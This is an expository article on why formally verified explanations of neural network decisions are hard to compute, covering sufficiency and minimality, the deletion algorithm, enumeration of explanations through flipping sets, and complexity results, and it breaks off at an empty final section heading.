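# Why formal explanations of neural networks are hard to scale

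## What a formal explanation is and how one is computed

A formal explanation of a neural network's decision is a set of input features together with a proof that those features determine the decision. A neural network is a function with many learned weights that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns a decision, such as the name of the traffic sign in the picture. In this example, the proof shows that if the pixels in the explanation keep their values, the network returns the same name however the other pixels change within stated limits. Researchers have computed such explanations since about 2018, but mostly for very small networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) puts the practical limit for the strictest kind at networks with tens of non-linear units, or with few inputs. Current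 image classifiers can have hundreds of thousands of non-linear units.

Most common explanation tools score the input features instead. LIME and SHAP, the two best known, fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around the input and score each feature by its role in that model. Neither proves that the high-scoring features suffice for the decision.

An explanation that omits a relevant feature can hide a bias. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) give the example of a dermatology model. Suppose the explanation of a diagnosis lists only the patient's skin lesions, but patients with the same lesions and a different skin tone receive a different diagnosis. The explanation is then wrong, and it conceals the effect of skin tone. They also tested Anchors, a method that selects patches of an image that very probably preserve the decision. They pasted each explanation over 1,000 other images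 from the same dataset and counted it as robust only if the decision never changed. Of 100 explanations for handwritten digits, 37 passed, and of 100 for traffic signs, 15 passed. The comparison somewhat favors the formal method, because VeriX's proofs in that experiment covered changes of at most 5% per pixel for digits and 0.5% for signs, whereas the pasting replaced pixels outright.

### Sufficiency and minimality

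A feature is one input variable of the model: a pixel, a column in a table, a word. To fix a feature is to hold it at its value in the input under explanation, and to free it is to let it vary. How far it may vary depends on the perturbation domain, the set of altered inputs that the guarantee covers. Write $f$ for the function that maps an input to the network's decision, $x$ for the input, $\Omega(x)$ for the perturbation domain and $S$ for a set of features. Then $S$ is a sufficient explanation if

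$$\forall x' \in \Omega(x):\quad \big(x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

In words: every altered input in the domain that agrees with the original on $S$ receives the same decision. An altered input that agrees on $S$ and receives a different decision is a counterexample, and a single one is enough to show that $S$ is not sufficient. (Some networks return a number instead of a class, for example an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. There Wu and colleagues count the decision as unchanged if the number moves by no more than a set tolerance.)

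The earliest work let free features take any value. Later work often restricts them to values within a distance ε of the original, because a picture with arbitrary pixel values is mostly noise that no camera would produce. The explanation depends on ε. For one handwritten "0", Wu and colleagues found that all the pixels could change by 1% at once without affecting the decision. At that ε, the empty set is a sufficient explanation, but it gives no information about which pixels matter. With a larger ε, more pixels have to stay fixed. A proof for one ε doesn't guarantee that the decision will hold under larger changes.

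Fixing every feature is always sufficient, because only the original input then remains, so a useful definition must also require some form of minimality. A subset-minimal explanation is a sufficient explanation that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A smallest explanation has the fewest features of all sufficient explanations. It is always subset-minimal, but other subset-minimal explanations can be larger.

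Sufficient explanations are also called abductive explanations, sufficient reasons or robust explanations, but papers use these terms differently. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) reserves "abductive explanation" for subset-minimal sets, while *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any sufficient set. *VeriX* uses "optimal" to mean subset-minimal, a weaker condition than the word suggests.

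### An example with three features

Take three features, each either 0 or 1, and the function $f = x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$). The decision is 1 if the first feature is 1, or if the second and third both are. Let the input be (1,1,1), which gives the decision 1, and let the perturbation domain contain all eight possible inputs. There are also eight sets of features that one could fix:

| Fixed features | Sufficient? | Counterexample |
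|---|---|---|
| none | no | (0,0,0) |
| {1} | yes | – |
| {2} | no | (0,1,0) |
| {3} | no | (0,0,1) |
| {1,2} | yes | – |
| {1,3} | yes | – |
| {2,3} | yes | – |
| {1,2,3} | yes | – |

Five of the eight sets are sufficient, and two of those, {1} and {2,3}, are subset-minimal. The set {1,2} is not minimal because it is still sufficient without feature 2. Neither feature can be removed from {2,3}, since {2} and {3} each admit a counterexample. The decision therefore has two correct explanations with no feature in common, and the smallest, {1}, is half the size of the other. The same thing happens with continuous features. Boumazouza and colleagues draw a three-dimensional classifier in which fixing the second feature alone leaves a plane of altered inputs that contains a counterexample. Fixing the second and third leaves a line that contains none. Fixing the first alone is also sufficient.

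The table also shows that adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, a property called monotone sufficiency. Fixing one more feature only removes altered inputs from consideration, so it cannot introduce a counterexample.

### The deletion algorithm

One can write out the whole table for three binary features but not for 784 pixels, so the standard method tests only a few of the possible sets. Wu and colleagues trace this method to a technique that Chinneck and Dravnieks published in 1991 for finding a minimal set of conflicting constraints in a linear program.

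1. Fix every feature, and choose a traversal order, the order in which the features get their turn.
2. Free the next feature in the order, in addition to those that are already free.
3. Ask a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, whether the features still fixed are sufficient. If they are, the new feature stays free for good. If the verifier finds a counterexample, fix the feature again, also for good.
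4. When every feature has had its turn, return those that are still fixed.

Step 3 is a sufficiency check, and the set under test is a candidate. On the example, the two orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 run like this:

| Order | Feature freed | Candidate | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | {2,3} | sufficient | 1 stays free |
| | 2 | {3} | counterexample (0,0,1) | 2 stays fixed |
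| | 3 | {2} | counterexample (0,1,0) | 3 stays fixed; result {2,3} |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | {1,2} | sufficient | 3 stays free |
| | 2 | {1} | sufficient | 2 stays free |
| | 1 | none | counterexample (0,0,0) | 1 stays fixed; result {1} |

Each run takes three checks, one per feature, and ends in a subset-minimal explanation. No second pass is necessary because the set of free features only grows during a run, so a counterexample found at one check remains valid at the end of the run. In the first run, for example, feature 2 stays fixed because of the counterexample (0,0,1), which changes features 1 and 2. Feature 1 is still free at the end, so dropping feature 2 from the explanation would still allow the same counterexample.

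Each check must keep the previously freed features free, though. In the example, any one feature can safely be freed on its own, because {2,3}, {1,3} and {1,2} are all sufficient. But if all three are freed because of those separate results, the guarantee no longer holds. Boumazouza and colleagues make the general point that features which are irrelevant one by one can be critical together.

On an actual network, the verifier may also run out of time. De Palma and colleagues give the example of a small classifier for breast cancer data with nine input features and ε = 0.6. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 can vary, finds a counterexample when feature 6 is freed, times out on feature 7, proves that feature 8 can vary, and times out on feature 9. A feature whose check times out has to stay fixed, because the verifier hasn't proved that it can vary. The resulting explanation {6,7,9}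 is sufficient, but it may not be minimal, since features 7 and 9 may be unnecessary.

### Why the order matters

The order 1, 2, 3 gave the worse result because it freed the most influential feature first. Once $x_1$ can be 0, the decision depends on both of the other features, so both must stay fixed. Freeing weak features first keeps the decision further from flipping, so most implementations try to put them at the front of the order.

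The order in which pixels are freed can greatly affect the size of an image's explanation. Wu and colleagues estimated each pixel's influence by changing it alone and recording how much the network's confidence in its decision fell, then freed pixels from the least to the most influential. For handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images, the average explanation had 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. For traffic signs the difference was much smaller, with 357 pixels compared with 384.

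Such a ranking is a heuristic and can miss the interactions that matter. In the three-feature example, changing any single feature of (1,1,1) leaves the decision at 1, so a score based on the decision alone would rate all three features equally and give no reason to prefer the good order. A real network's confidence might break the tie. Boumazouza and colleagues consider the approach circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to show.

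The order in which deletion tests features affects where the explanation lies as well as its size. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) ran deletion on images of the digits 1 and 3, row by row from the top left corner. The pixels that stayed fixed were at the bottom, because they were tested last. When deletion started with the pixels farthest from the centre, the explanation contained pixels nearer the middle. Both explanations are correct, but a person who sees only one could easily take it for *the* reason for the decision.

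### From Boolean logic to neural networks

The sets {1} and {2,3} correspond to prime implicants in Boolean logic. An implicant of a function is a combination of values that guarantees the function is true, and it is prime if no value can be removed without losing that guarantee. The example function has two prime implicants, $x_1$ and ($x_2$ AND $x_3$). Engineers have long used prime implicants to simplify circuits, and *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) lists fault diagnosis and reliability analysis among their other uses.

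A prime implicant is defined for the function as a whole. According to *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021), it explains the decision on a particular input when it is true of that input. At (1,0,1), for example, $x_1$ still explains the decision, but ($x_2$ AND $x_3$) does not, because $x_2$ is 0.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, applied the idea to classifiers that compute the probability of a class from the features. They converted each classifier into a decision diagram, a branching chart that gives the same yes or no as the classifier on every input, and derived the prime implicants from the chart. In their toy model of university admissions, an applicant has work experience and good grades, has passed the entrance exam and is applying for the first time. The classifier admits her,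 and the decision has three subset-minimal explanations: experience and grades; experience, exam and first application; and grades, exam and first application.

A more realistic example used the voting records of US members of Congress, with only 16 votes as features. A simple model classified one member as a Republican, and that classification had 30 subset-minimal explanations. The two shortest contained nine votes each, more than half of the record.

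However, the diagram's size can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev and colleagues avoided the diagram by writing the network itself as a set of constraints and giving these to a solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values satisfying all constraints at once. The solver checks whether some input agrees with the fixed features but receives a different decision. If no such input exists, the fixed features are sufficient. The deletion algorithm then only needs repeated calls to the solver, and it works for any model that can be written as constraints.

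The faster solver took less than a second per explanation, on average, on every tabular dataset. These datasets had 9 to 32 features, and the networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. On MNIST images, where the networks had 15 or 20 hidden neurons and distinguished only two digits, an explanation took 53 seconds on average and contained 64% of the pixels, or about 500.

### What the total cost consists of

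Deletion makes one check per feature, so Wu and colleagues give its running time as the number of features times the time per check. An MNIST image takes 784 checks whatever the network, although finding a smallest explanation may take exponentially many. The time per check is unpredictable. In *VeriX*, an MNIST explanation took 175 seconds on average, or less than a quarter of a second per check. The time limit was 300 seconds per check, and if every check had reached it, one image would have taken 65 hours.

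Larger networks bring the computation closer to that bad case. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a faster successor to *VeriX* that tests features in batches, so it needs fewer checks when many features are irrelevant. Boumazouza and colleagues tried that successor with a complete verifier, one that always reaches an answer given enough time, on a small residual network for 32-by-32 colour photographs. They treated each pixel as one feature, giving 1,024 features, only about 30% more than in an MNIST image. The runs consistently timed out or ran out of memory. That increase in features is too small to explain the failures; the bigger network made the individual checks much harder. Allowing more time would not help the runs that ran out of memory.

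Repeated work also adds to the running time. The network stays the same from one check to the next, and under plain deletion the set of free features changes by one or two members. But a verifier that stores nothing between calls starts each proof from the beginning, 784 times for a single handwritten digit.

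## How many candidate explanations there are, and why the smallest is hard to find

Each feature is either fixed or free, so $n$ features give $2^n$ candidate explanations. Nine features give 512, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit give about $10^{236}$. Deletion tests only one candidate per feature, or 784 for an MNIST digit. These checks are enough to find a subset-minimal explanation because sufficiency is monotone, so one check can decide many candidates. For instance, a counterexample to one candidate also rules out all its subsets. But deletion finds only one subset-minimal explanation, and it doesn't show how many others exist or whether any of them is smaller.

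### The number of subset-minimal explanations

A subset-minimal explanation never contains another one, because the larger set would then include features it doesn't need. By Sperner's theorem (1928), a collection of subsets of $n$ features in which none contains another has at most $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ members, the number of ways to choose half of the features (rounded down if $n$ is odd). For three features the bound is three, and the earlier example, $x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$), had two subset-minimal explanations.

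A majority vote reaches the bound. Take 21 features, each 0 or 1, and a function that returns 1 if at least 11 of them are 1. Let the input be all ones, and let the perturbation domain contain all possible inputs. Fixing any 11 features guarantees the decision, whatever the other ten do. Fixing only ten doesn't, because the 11 free features could all become 0. Every set of 11 features is therefore subset-minimal, and the number of such sets is

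$$\binom{21}{11} = 352{,}716.$$

With 41 features, there are already 269 billion of these explanations, and two of them may have only one feature in common. There are this many even though the model is just a single artificial neuron that adds up its inputs and compares the sum with 10.5.

Trained models can also have an enormous number of subset-minimal explanations. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, counted them for decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes/no tests. Each test, such as whether a pixel is brighter than some value, counts as a feature here, so one column of a dataset can supply several features. The table shows results for four of their 90 datasets.

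| Dataset | Features used by the tree (average) | Subset-minimal explanations per decision (median) | Most for one decision | Smallest explanations per decision (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 46 | 16 | 444 | 2 |
| Spambase (spam e-mail) | 265 | 15,712 | 2.5 billion | 4 |
| MNIST digits 3 and 8 | 251 | 14.8 million | 16.9 trillion | 32 |
| Lending | 1,131 | 459 trillion | 9.4 × 10³⁰ | 3 |

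When an input has many explanations, a single one may not represent the others. One digit image has 19,115,685 subset-minimal explanations. Audemard and colleagues found that six features occur in all of them and 94 occur in at least one. A person who sees only one explanation can't tell which of its features are among those six.

### Listing all the explanations

Deletion finds one subset-minimal explanation per run. It can reach any of them, since it returns a given explanation whenever the traversal order starts with all the features outside it. But listing them all this way is difficult, because there are $n!$ orders, many of them lead to the same explanation, and the runs don't show whether any explanations are still missing.

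Enumeration algorithms therefore also collect the ways in which the decision can change. A set of features is a flipping set if changing only those features can flip the decision. It is minimal if no proper subset is a flipping set. Papers usually call a minimal flipping set a contrastive explanation. In the three-feature example, with the input (1,1,1), the minimal flipping sets are {1,2} and {1,3}. Changing features 1 and 2 gives (0,0,1), changing 1 and 3 gives (0,1,0), and the decision for both is 0.

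Every sufficient explanation must share a feature with every flipping set. If it missed one, all the features in that flipping set would be free, and the flip would be a counterexample. Conversely, any set $S$ that shares a feature with every minimal flipping set is sufficient. If it were not, some counterexample would change only features outside $S$, and those changed features would contain a minimal flipping set that $S$ misses. The subset-minimal explanations are therefore exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal flipping set. In the example, {1} and {2,3} each share a feature with both {1,2} and {1,3}.

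Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved this duality for explanations of machine learning models in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), building on Reiter's 1980s work on fault diagnosis. The duality also holds in reverse, meaning that the minimal flipping sets are the minimal sets that intersect every subset-minimal explanation. A feature therefore occurs in some subset-minimal explanation exactly when it occurs in some minimal flipping set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states.

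A few flipping sets can be informative even when computing the full list is infeasible. A feature that can flip the decision alone belongs to every explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees to tell real MNIST digits from generated ones. Changing a single pixel near the border flipped the ensemble's decision on one real "6". Some of the generated images had grey border pixels, which are rare in real digits, and the model had learned to rely on that defect.

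The duality leads to a loop that finds the explanations in order of size:

1. Compute a smallest set of features that intersects every flipping set found so far.
2. Check whether this candidate is sufficient. If the verifier returns a counterexample, the changed features form a new flipping set. Add it to the list and go back to step 1.
3. If the candidate is sufficient, record it. To find further explanations, exclude it and everything that contains it, then go back to step 1. Stop when no candidate is left.

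The first explanation recorded is a smallest one, because every explanation must intersect all the flipping sets on the list and no smaller set does. On the three-feature example the loop can run like this:

| Flipping sets known | Candidate | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | counterexample (0,0,1); add {1,2} |
| {1,2} | {2} | counterexample (0,1,0); add {1,3} |
| {1,2}, {1,3} | {1} | sufficient; a smallest explanation |
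| {1,2}, {1,3} | {2,3} | sufficient |

After the fourth check, every remaining set either contains a recorded explanation or shares no element with some flipping set, so the list is complete. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns, 2023) used the same duality to find provably optimal explanation steps for logic puzzles.

Step 1 is itself NP-hard, but according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), modern optimization solvers can handle it in practice, and going through the flipping sets is often more efficient than searching for a smallest explanation directly. If the loop has to stop before it finds an explanation, the size of the last candidate is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation.

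How well this works depends on the number of flipping sets. For the median Lending decision, Audemard and colleagues counted 157 minimal flipping sets, compared with 459 trillion subset-minimal explanations. For the majority vote, by contrast, the loop must collect 352,716 flipping sets to exclude every candidate of size ten. Each flipping set has at least 11 features, which leaves at most ten outside it, so it can rule out at most one of those candidates. Deletion finds an explanation of the same size as the loop's in 21 checks, but it doesn't prove that no smaller one exists.

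Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation for every decision they tested on six tabular datasets, again with tree ensembles. Their model had 50 shallow trees per class, so the counts aren't comparable with those for the single large trees above. The Lending dataset was the easiest. A decision there had about two explanations, and listing them took 16 solver calls and 0.1 seconds. On the German credit data, a decision had 59 explanations on average, and listing them took 748 calls and 17 seconds. The hardest decision took 7,829 calls. Making this many calls is practical if each takes a few hundredths of a second. If each call ran to the 300-second limit that Wu and colleagues set for a network verifier, 748 calls would take more than two days.

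### Why finding the smallest is harder than checking one set

A sufficiency check concerns one given set. A search for the smallest explanation adds a second layer, the choice of the set. Stated as a yes/no question with a size limit $k$, it becomes

$$\exists S,\ |S| \le k,\ \ \forall x' \in \Omega(x):\quad \big(x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \Rightarrow f(x') = f(x).$$

The question is whether any set of at most $k$ features passes the sufficiency check. A counterexample shows that one set fails, but it rules out only some of the candidate sets.

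Complexity theory sorts such questions by how the worst-case time to answer them grows with the size of the input. A problem is polynomial if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. NP contains the yes/no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that one can verify in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which every "no" does. A sufficiency check is in coNP because a counterexample is short and one run of the network confirms it. The complete problems of a class are its hardest members, and most researchers believe that no polynomial algorithm exists for the NP-complete or coNP-complete ones. In the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level higher, a "yes" still has short evidence, here the set $S$, but verifying it is itself a coNP problem.

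Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, determined where these problems fall for models with binary features:

| Model | Check one set | Find a smallest explanation | Find a smallest flipping set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
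| Multilayer perceptron (ReLU) | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

A perceptron is a single neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Each feature has a fixed weight, so we can calculate how far the sum could fall if that feature were free to vary. To find out whether some set of $k$ features suffices, we only need to check the set with the $k$ largest possible falls. The majority vote is a perceptron with equal weights, so this method finds the answer, 11, immediately, while the general loop needs hundreds of thousands of rounds.

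In a decision tree, it is easy to check whether a set of features explains a decision. The check goes through each leaf with a different decision and tests whether the fixed features block the path to it. Finding a smallest explanation is still NP-complete, so the number of possible sets is an obstacle even when each check is fast.

For a multilayer perceptron, the plain form of a neural network, finding the smallest explanation is hard, and so is checking each candidate. Checking is a verification problem, but both tasks are hard because such a network can reproduce any Boolean circuit, so hard questions about logical formulas can become questions about networks. The network does not have to be deep, since the hardness results of Barceló and colleagues already hold for a small, fixed number of layers.

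The last column shows that flipping a decision is an easier problem than guaranteeing it. Running the network once on the altered input verifies a small flipping set.

### Approximating the smallest size

An explanation close to the smallest size would often be good enough. An algorithm approximates the smallest explanation within a factor $r$ if its result never has more than $r$ times as many features. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved that for ReLU networks, approximating the smallest sufficient explanation within a factor of $n^{1/2-\gamma}$ is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for every $\gamma > 0$, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ. They also proved that the exact problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the features are continuous.

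For 784 features, the square root of $n$ is 28, so if the smallest explanation had ten pixels, a result larger by that factor would have 280. This only indicates scale, because the theorem concerns growth as $n$ increases and sets no limit for a particular image size.

Under a weaker definition of sufficiency, a candidate set is easy to check, but the smallest one is still hard to find. In this baseline version, every free feature takes a preset value, such as black for a pixel, and the set is sufficient if the network's decision stays the same. Checking a candidate therefore takes a single run of the network. Finding the smallest set is still NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues proved that approximating it within a factor of $n^{1-\gamma}$ is NP-hard. Returning all $n$ features is already within a factor of $n$, provided the smallest set isn't empty. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time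 algorithm can guarantee a much better approximation than that.

### When the problem becomes tractable

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) identified cases in which small explanations can be computed in polynomial time, even for neural networks. These explanations are global, meaning they describe which features matter to the model across many inputs, whereas a local explanation concerns one decision. The guarantee is also probabilistic. Each input has some probability of keeping the same decision when the chosen features are fixed and the rest vary at random, and the average of these probabilities must reach a threshold $\delta$.

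If the random inputs come from a finite dataset, the average is easy to compute by running the model on the data and counting. The average also never falls when a feature is added to the set. A greedy algorithm can therefore start with all features and repeatedly drop the one whose removal lowers the average least, until any further removal would take the average below $\delta$. The resulting set is subset-minimal, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the model does. If the features are also statistically independent, a second greedy algorithm, which adds features one by one, finds a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible for a fixed dataset.

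Under the probabilistic definition, adding a feature to an explanation can lower the probability, and finding even a subset-minimal explanation of a single decision is still NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest explanation within any bounded factor, even if the dataset has only one entry.

The tractable cases solve a different problem from the original one. An average over a dataset guarantees nothing about an individual decision, such as why a particular applicant was refused a loan. The independence assumption is also strong. Neighbouring pixels, for example, tend to have similar brightness. The number of explanations can still be large under the new definition. With $\delta = 1$, a model has exactly one subset-minimal global explanation, but Bassan and colleagues showed that for other thresholds the number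 can grow like $2^n/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate as Sperner's bound.

### Worst cases and typical inputs

All these hardness results concern the worst case. On standard assumptions, NP-hardness rules out an algorithm that is fast on every network and every input, but an algorithm could still be fast on most networks that people train. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on the worst case as a limitation of their analysis, and the 2025 paper on approximation notes that its limits don't directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods.

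Finding a smallest explanation for a decision tree's output is NP-complete, but it can be fast in practice. Audemard and colleagues listed all the smallest explanations for every decision they sampled on 87 of their 90 datasets. On the other three, a few decisions had more than 10,000, which exceeded the limit they had set. The median time was above one second for only two datasets. Simple greedy deletion often found a smallest explanation too. On the digits 4 and 9, the median explanation had 22 features with either method. Across the 12 datasets reported in detail, the medians differed only once, with 14 features for greedy deletion and 13 for the smallest explanations.

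This evidence applies only partly to neural networks, because each check on a tree takes little compute and the tree's flipping sets can be read off its paths. Greedy deletion also seems less reliable on networks. In the MNIST experiment by Wu and colleagues, replacing a random traversal order with a better one shortened the average explanation by more than a third, so the random order usually ended well above the smallest size. It is unknown how close the better order came to the smallest size, because a deletion run provides no lower bound.

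## When minimality takes one pass to check and when it takes exponentially many checks

An explanation with $k$ features is subset-minimal if none of its $2^k-1$ proper subsets is sufficient. Under the strict definition of sufficiency, the decision must hold for every altered input in the perturbation domain. In that case, once the set itself has passed its check, proving minimality takes only $k$ more checks, one with each feature removed. For $k = 30$, that is 30 checks, although there are more than a billion proper subsets. Under two common weaker definitions, however, the number of checks can be exponential in $k$.

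### The proof for the strict definition

The shortcut works because sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. Suppose that $S$ is sufficient, and that freeing any one of its features makes it insufficient. Let $T$ be any proper subset of $S$. Then $T$ lacks some feature $i$ of $S$, so it is contained in $S\setminus\{i\}$. If $T$ were sufficient, $S\setminus\{i\}$ would be too, which contradicts the assumption. So $k$ checks, one for each feature of $S$, are enough to show that none of its $2^k-1$ proper subsets is sufficient.

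Deletion doesn't need a separate round of these checks. Freed features stay free, so the counterexample that kept a feature fixed is still valid at the end of the run, when more features vary. That feature still can't be freed, so one pass of $n$ checks always ends in a subset-minimal explanation.

Any exponential running time must then come from either the individual check, which is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, or the search for a smallest explanation. Some architectures avoid an exponential search. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which each feature passes through its own small network and the results are summed. A preprocessing step ranks the features by how far each can push the sum towards the other decision. The top features in this ranking form a smallest explanation, and a binary search finds the cut-off in about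 ten checks for 784 features. The binary search also needs monotone sufficiency, because one failed check has to rule out every shorter list. These models are less expressive than general networks and cannot represent a condition like "$x_1$ equals $x_2$".

### When free features take a baseline value

The baseline definition sets every free feature to one preset value. This makes each check fast, but sufficiency is no longer monotone, so adding a feature to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. For text, Bassan, Eliav and Gur suggest using the mask token as the baseline, since it stands for a hidden word in the training of some language models.

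Take $f = x_3$ AND ($x_1$ equals $x_2$), the input (1,1,1) and the baseline 0. The decision is 1.

| Fixed features | Input to the model | Decision | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | (1,1,1) | 1 | yes |
| {2,3} | (0,1,1) | 0 | no |
| {1,3} | (1,0,1) | 0 | no |
| {1,2} | (1,1,0) | 0 | no |
| {3} | (0,0,1) | 1 | yes |
| {1} | (1,0,0) | 0 | no |
| {2} | (0,1,0) | 0 | no |
| none | (0,0,0) | 0 | no |

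Deletion starts with all three features and cannot free any one of them alone, so it returns {1,2,3} in every traversal order. But {3} is sufficient, because features 1 and 2 still match when both are 0. An algorithm would have to free both at once to find {3}. The earlier proof fails because {3} is sufficient but the larger set {1,3} is not.

A sufficient set is locally minimal if freeing any single feature makes it insufficient. The set {1,2,3} is locally minimal here but not subset-minimal. The two properties coincide when sufficiency is monotone. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) points out that most algorithms for subset-minimal explanations compute a locally minimal set and rely on this equivalence.

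Establishing subset-minimality can take exponentially many checks. Suppose the input is all ones and the baseline is 0. Each candidate set then corresponds to exactly one input, with ones at the fixed features and zeros elsewhere, so any pattern of sufficient and insufficient sets can occur. If the function returns 1 only on the all-ones input and one other input, hidden from the algorithm, then only one proper subset is sufficient, and a failed check rules out only the candidate it tested. An algorithm that learns about the function only through such checks may have to try every proper subset, which takes about a million checks for 20 features.

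An algorithm that reads the network's weights could find the secret input in this example, but not in general. For any logical formula, we can build a network that returns 1 if the formula is true or if all features are 1. The full set is then subset-minimal exactly when no input other than all ones makes the formula true. A fast method for finding subset-minimal baseline explanations would therefore also decide whether a formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem.

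### When the decision only has to persist with probability δ

The probabilistic definition tolerates some counterexamples. A set $S$ is δ-sufficient if

$$\Pr_{z}\big[f(z)=f(x)\;\big|\;z_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in S\big]\;\ge\;\delta,$$

where $z$ is a random input. Papers on the subject mostly draw each free feature independently and uniformly from its possible values. With δ = 1 and finitely many possible inputs, this is the strict definition again.

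Take $f = x_1$ OR $x_2$ at the input (0,1), with δ = 0.7. The decision is 1.

| Fixed features | Probability of the same decision |
|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1 |
| {2} | 1 |
| {1} | 1/2 |
| none | 3/4 |

Fixing feature 1 at 0 lowers the probability of the decision from 3/4 to 1/2. Suppose the deletion algorithm tries to free feature 2 first. That would leave only feature 1 fixed, and 1/2 is too low, so feature 2 stays fixed. The algorithm then frees feature 1 and returns {2}. But the empty set passes with probability 3/4, so once feature 1 is free, feature 2 can be freed too.

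In this case the result isn't even locally minimal. The example shows that the algorithm may have to go through the features again, although *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* presents a single pass as a way to compute a locally minimal probabilistic explanation. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that starts over after every feature it frees. This takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ checks, which is quadratic rather than exponential. For 784 features, that is about 308,000 checks, compared with 784 for a single pass.

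Starting over doesn't always help, though. Arenas and colleagues give a decision tree with three features that returns 0 if exactly two features are 1, and returns 1 otherwise. For the input (1,1,1), the probability of the same output is 1 with all three features fixed, 1/2 with any one or two fixed, and 5/8 with none fixed. At δ = 5/8, only the full set and the empty set pass. Deletion gets stuck at the full set, regardless of the order or the number of passes. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) gives the same general warning about standard algorithms under this definition.

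### How hard probabilistic minimality is

Decision trees show the effect of losing monotone sufficiency most clearly, because checking whether a set of features is sufficient is easy under either definition. Each input reaches exactly one leaf, so the probability can be computed by counting, leaf by leaf, the inputs that match the fixed features and get the original decision, then dividing by the number of inputs that match the fixed features. Under the strict definition, deletion therefore finds a subset-minimal explanation in polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues proved that when δ may be smaller than 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = NP. Since each check still takes polynomial time, the difficulty lies entirely in choosing the set.

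The proof turns a logical formula, written as a list of clauses, into a tree. The probability that the tree returns 1 equals the average share of clauses satisfied when the unset variables are filled in at random. Some proper subset of the fixed features does at least as well as the whole set exactly when one can unset some variables without lowering this average. Deciding whether that is possible is at least as hard as finding a large clique in a graph, a group of nodes that all connect to each other.

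The table gives the worst-case results for uniformly random features. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

| Model | Compute the probability for one set | Find a subset-minimal explanation | Find a smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | #P-hard exactly, easy to estimate | polynomial if δ may shift slightly | polynomial if δ may shift slightly |
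| Decision tree | polynomial | not polynomial unless P = NP | not polynomial unless P = NP |
| Neural network | #P-hard exactly, easy to estimate | not polynomial unless P = NP | NP^PP-hard |

A "yes" answer to a problem in the class NP^PP has short evidence, here the set itself, but verifying it means deciding whether a large enough share of all outcomes is favourable. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that finding the smallest probabilistic explanation of a ReLU network remains this hard with continuous features. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves that the smallest size is hard even to approximate, even for trees, and the achievable approximation factor is hardly better than that of returning every feature.

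An algorithm does not have to test subsets one at a time. For decision trees, Arenas and colleagues encoded the choice of the set and the counting in a single logical formula, which a solver could handle for practical instances, including trees trained on MNIST. A similarly compact formula for neural networks is unlikely to exist, because it would put the NP^PP-hard problem in NP.

Local minimality is also a good substitute on trees. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which 99.8% of locally minimal explanations were provably subset-minimal. In the paper's own comparison on eight datasets, their average length differed from that of the smallest explanations by at most 0.2 features.

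### Models for which minimality is cheap again

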